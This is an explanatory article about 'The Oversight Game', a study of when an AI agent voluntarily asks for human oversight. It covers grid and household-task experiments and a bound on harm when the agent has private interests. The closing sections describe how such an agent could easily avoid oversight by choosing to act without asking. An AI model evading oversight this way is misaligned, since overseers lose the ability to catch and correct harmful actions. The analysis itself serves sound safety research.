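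Their first test was a small simulated grid. A program learned an efficient route across it, and then the researchers put lava in three places along that route. Learning programs played both the agent and the human. Entering lava carried a penalty of 50, while asking and overseeing carried a penalty of 0.1 each. If the agent asked and the human oversaw, the system took a random step that avoided the lava. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the players ended up intervening about 28% of the time, down from about half.

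### Two ways to coordinate

The players in the grid could also have learned never to ask or oversee. Ignoring everything that happens later, their shared payoff for one step into lava is:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

It is an equilibrium for the agent to ask and the human to oversee, but it is also an equilibrium for the agent to act and the human to trust. If the human never oversees, asking lowers the payoff by 0.1 and has no other effect. The same is true of overseeing if the agent never asks. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe policy with minimal oversight exists and that neither player can improve on it by switching to another safe strategy, but they don't prove that two learners will find it.

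It isn't surprising that the learners found it here. If the human oversees with probability h, asking is better for the agent by 50h − 0.1, which is positive whenever h is above 0.2%. Both players started out intervening about half the time, so h began far above that threshold. If the human almost stops overseeing and h falls below it, the agent does better to stop asking. Too many requests could make the human this inattentive. According to the plain-language summary of *The Oversight Game*, people who get too many stop giving useful answers.

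The second test used 144 simulated office and household tasks. In one, a user tells an assistant to unlock a smart lock for everyone invited to a party, without saying when their access should end. Never asking is worth −32 on average in this task, and asking at every step about −18. Asking only at the two risky steps is worth about 11 by the listed costs. (The paper gives 21, but it appears to leave out half the cost of those interventions.)

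Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model learned the roles of agent and human. On tasks held back from training, both intervened at more than 99% of risky steps and less than 4% of safe ones. When training began, they already intervened at about 85% of risky steps, with instructions to do so when an action could cause harm. Training mainly taught them to stop interrupting safe steps, which would save a real overseer a lot of time. But a real overseer doesn't learn by gradient descent alongside the agent, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with people to future work.

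### If the agent has other interests

The guarantee weakens if the agent cares about something besides the shared reward. Suppose each player's private interests add or subtract at most κ per step, and both count a payoff one step later as worth γ times as much. Then a switch from asking to acting that benefits the agent can cost the human up to

4κ / (1 − γ).

In the grid, γ is 0.99, so the bound is 400κ. A private interest worth only 0.125 per step raises it to 50, the full penalty for entering lava. The actual harm may be far smaller. In one variation, the agent and the human received different private penalties for intervening, and they still learned to avoid all violations. But those penalties didn't make violations beneficial to either of them.

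An agent with such a reason could easily avoid oversight, because the human can't override it when it chooses to act. Overman and Bayati made this choice deliberately, to study when an agent will accept oversight voluntarily. They focus on loss of control through misplaced trust or overload rather than through sabotage. The control layer can still make a badly behaved model safer, provided that the layer's own objective matches the shared reward.

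An overseer who can't assume this is much worse off than the overseer in the inspection game, who could keep her average loss to at most 5/6 whatever the agent wanted. In the lava example, the most an overseer can guarantee herself is about −50, because her oversight is worthless if the agent never asks.
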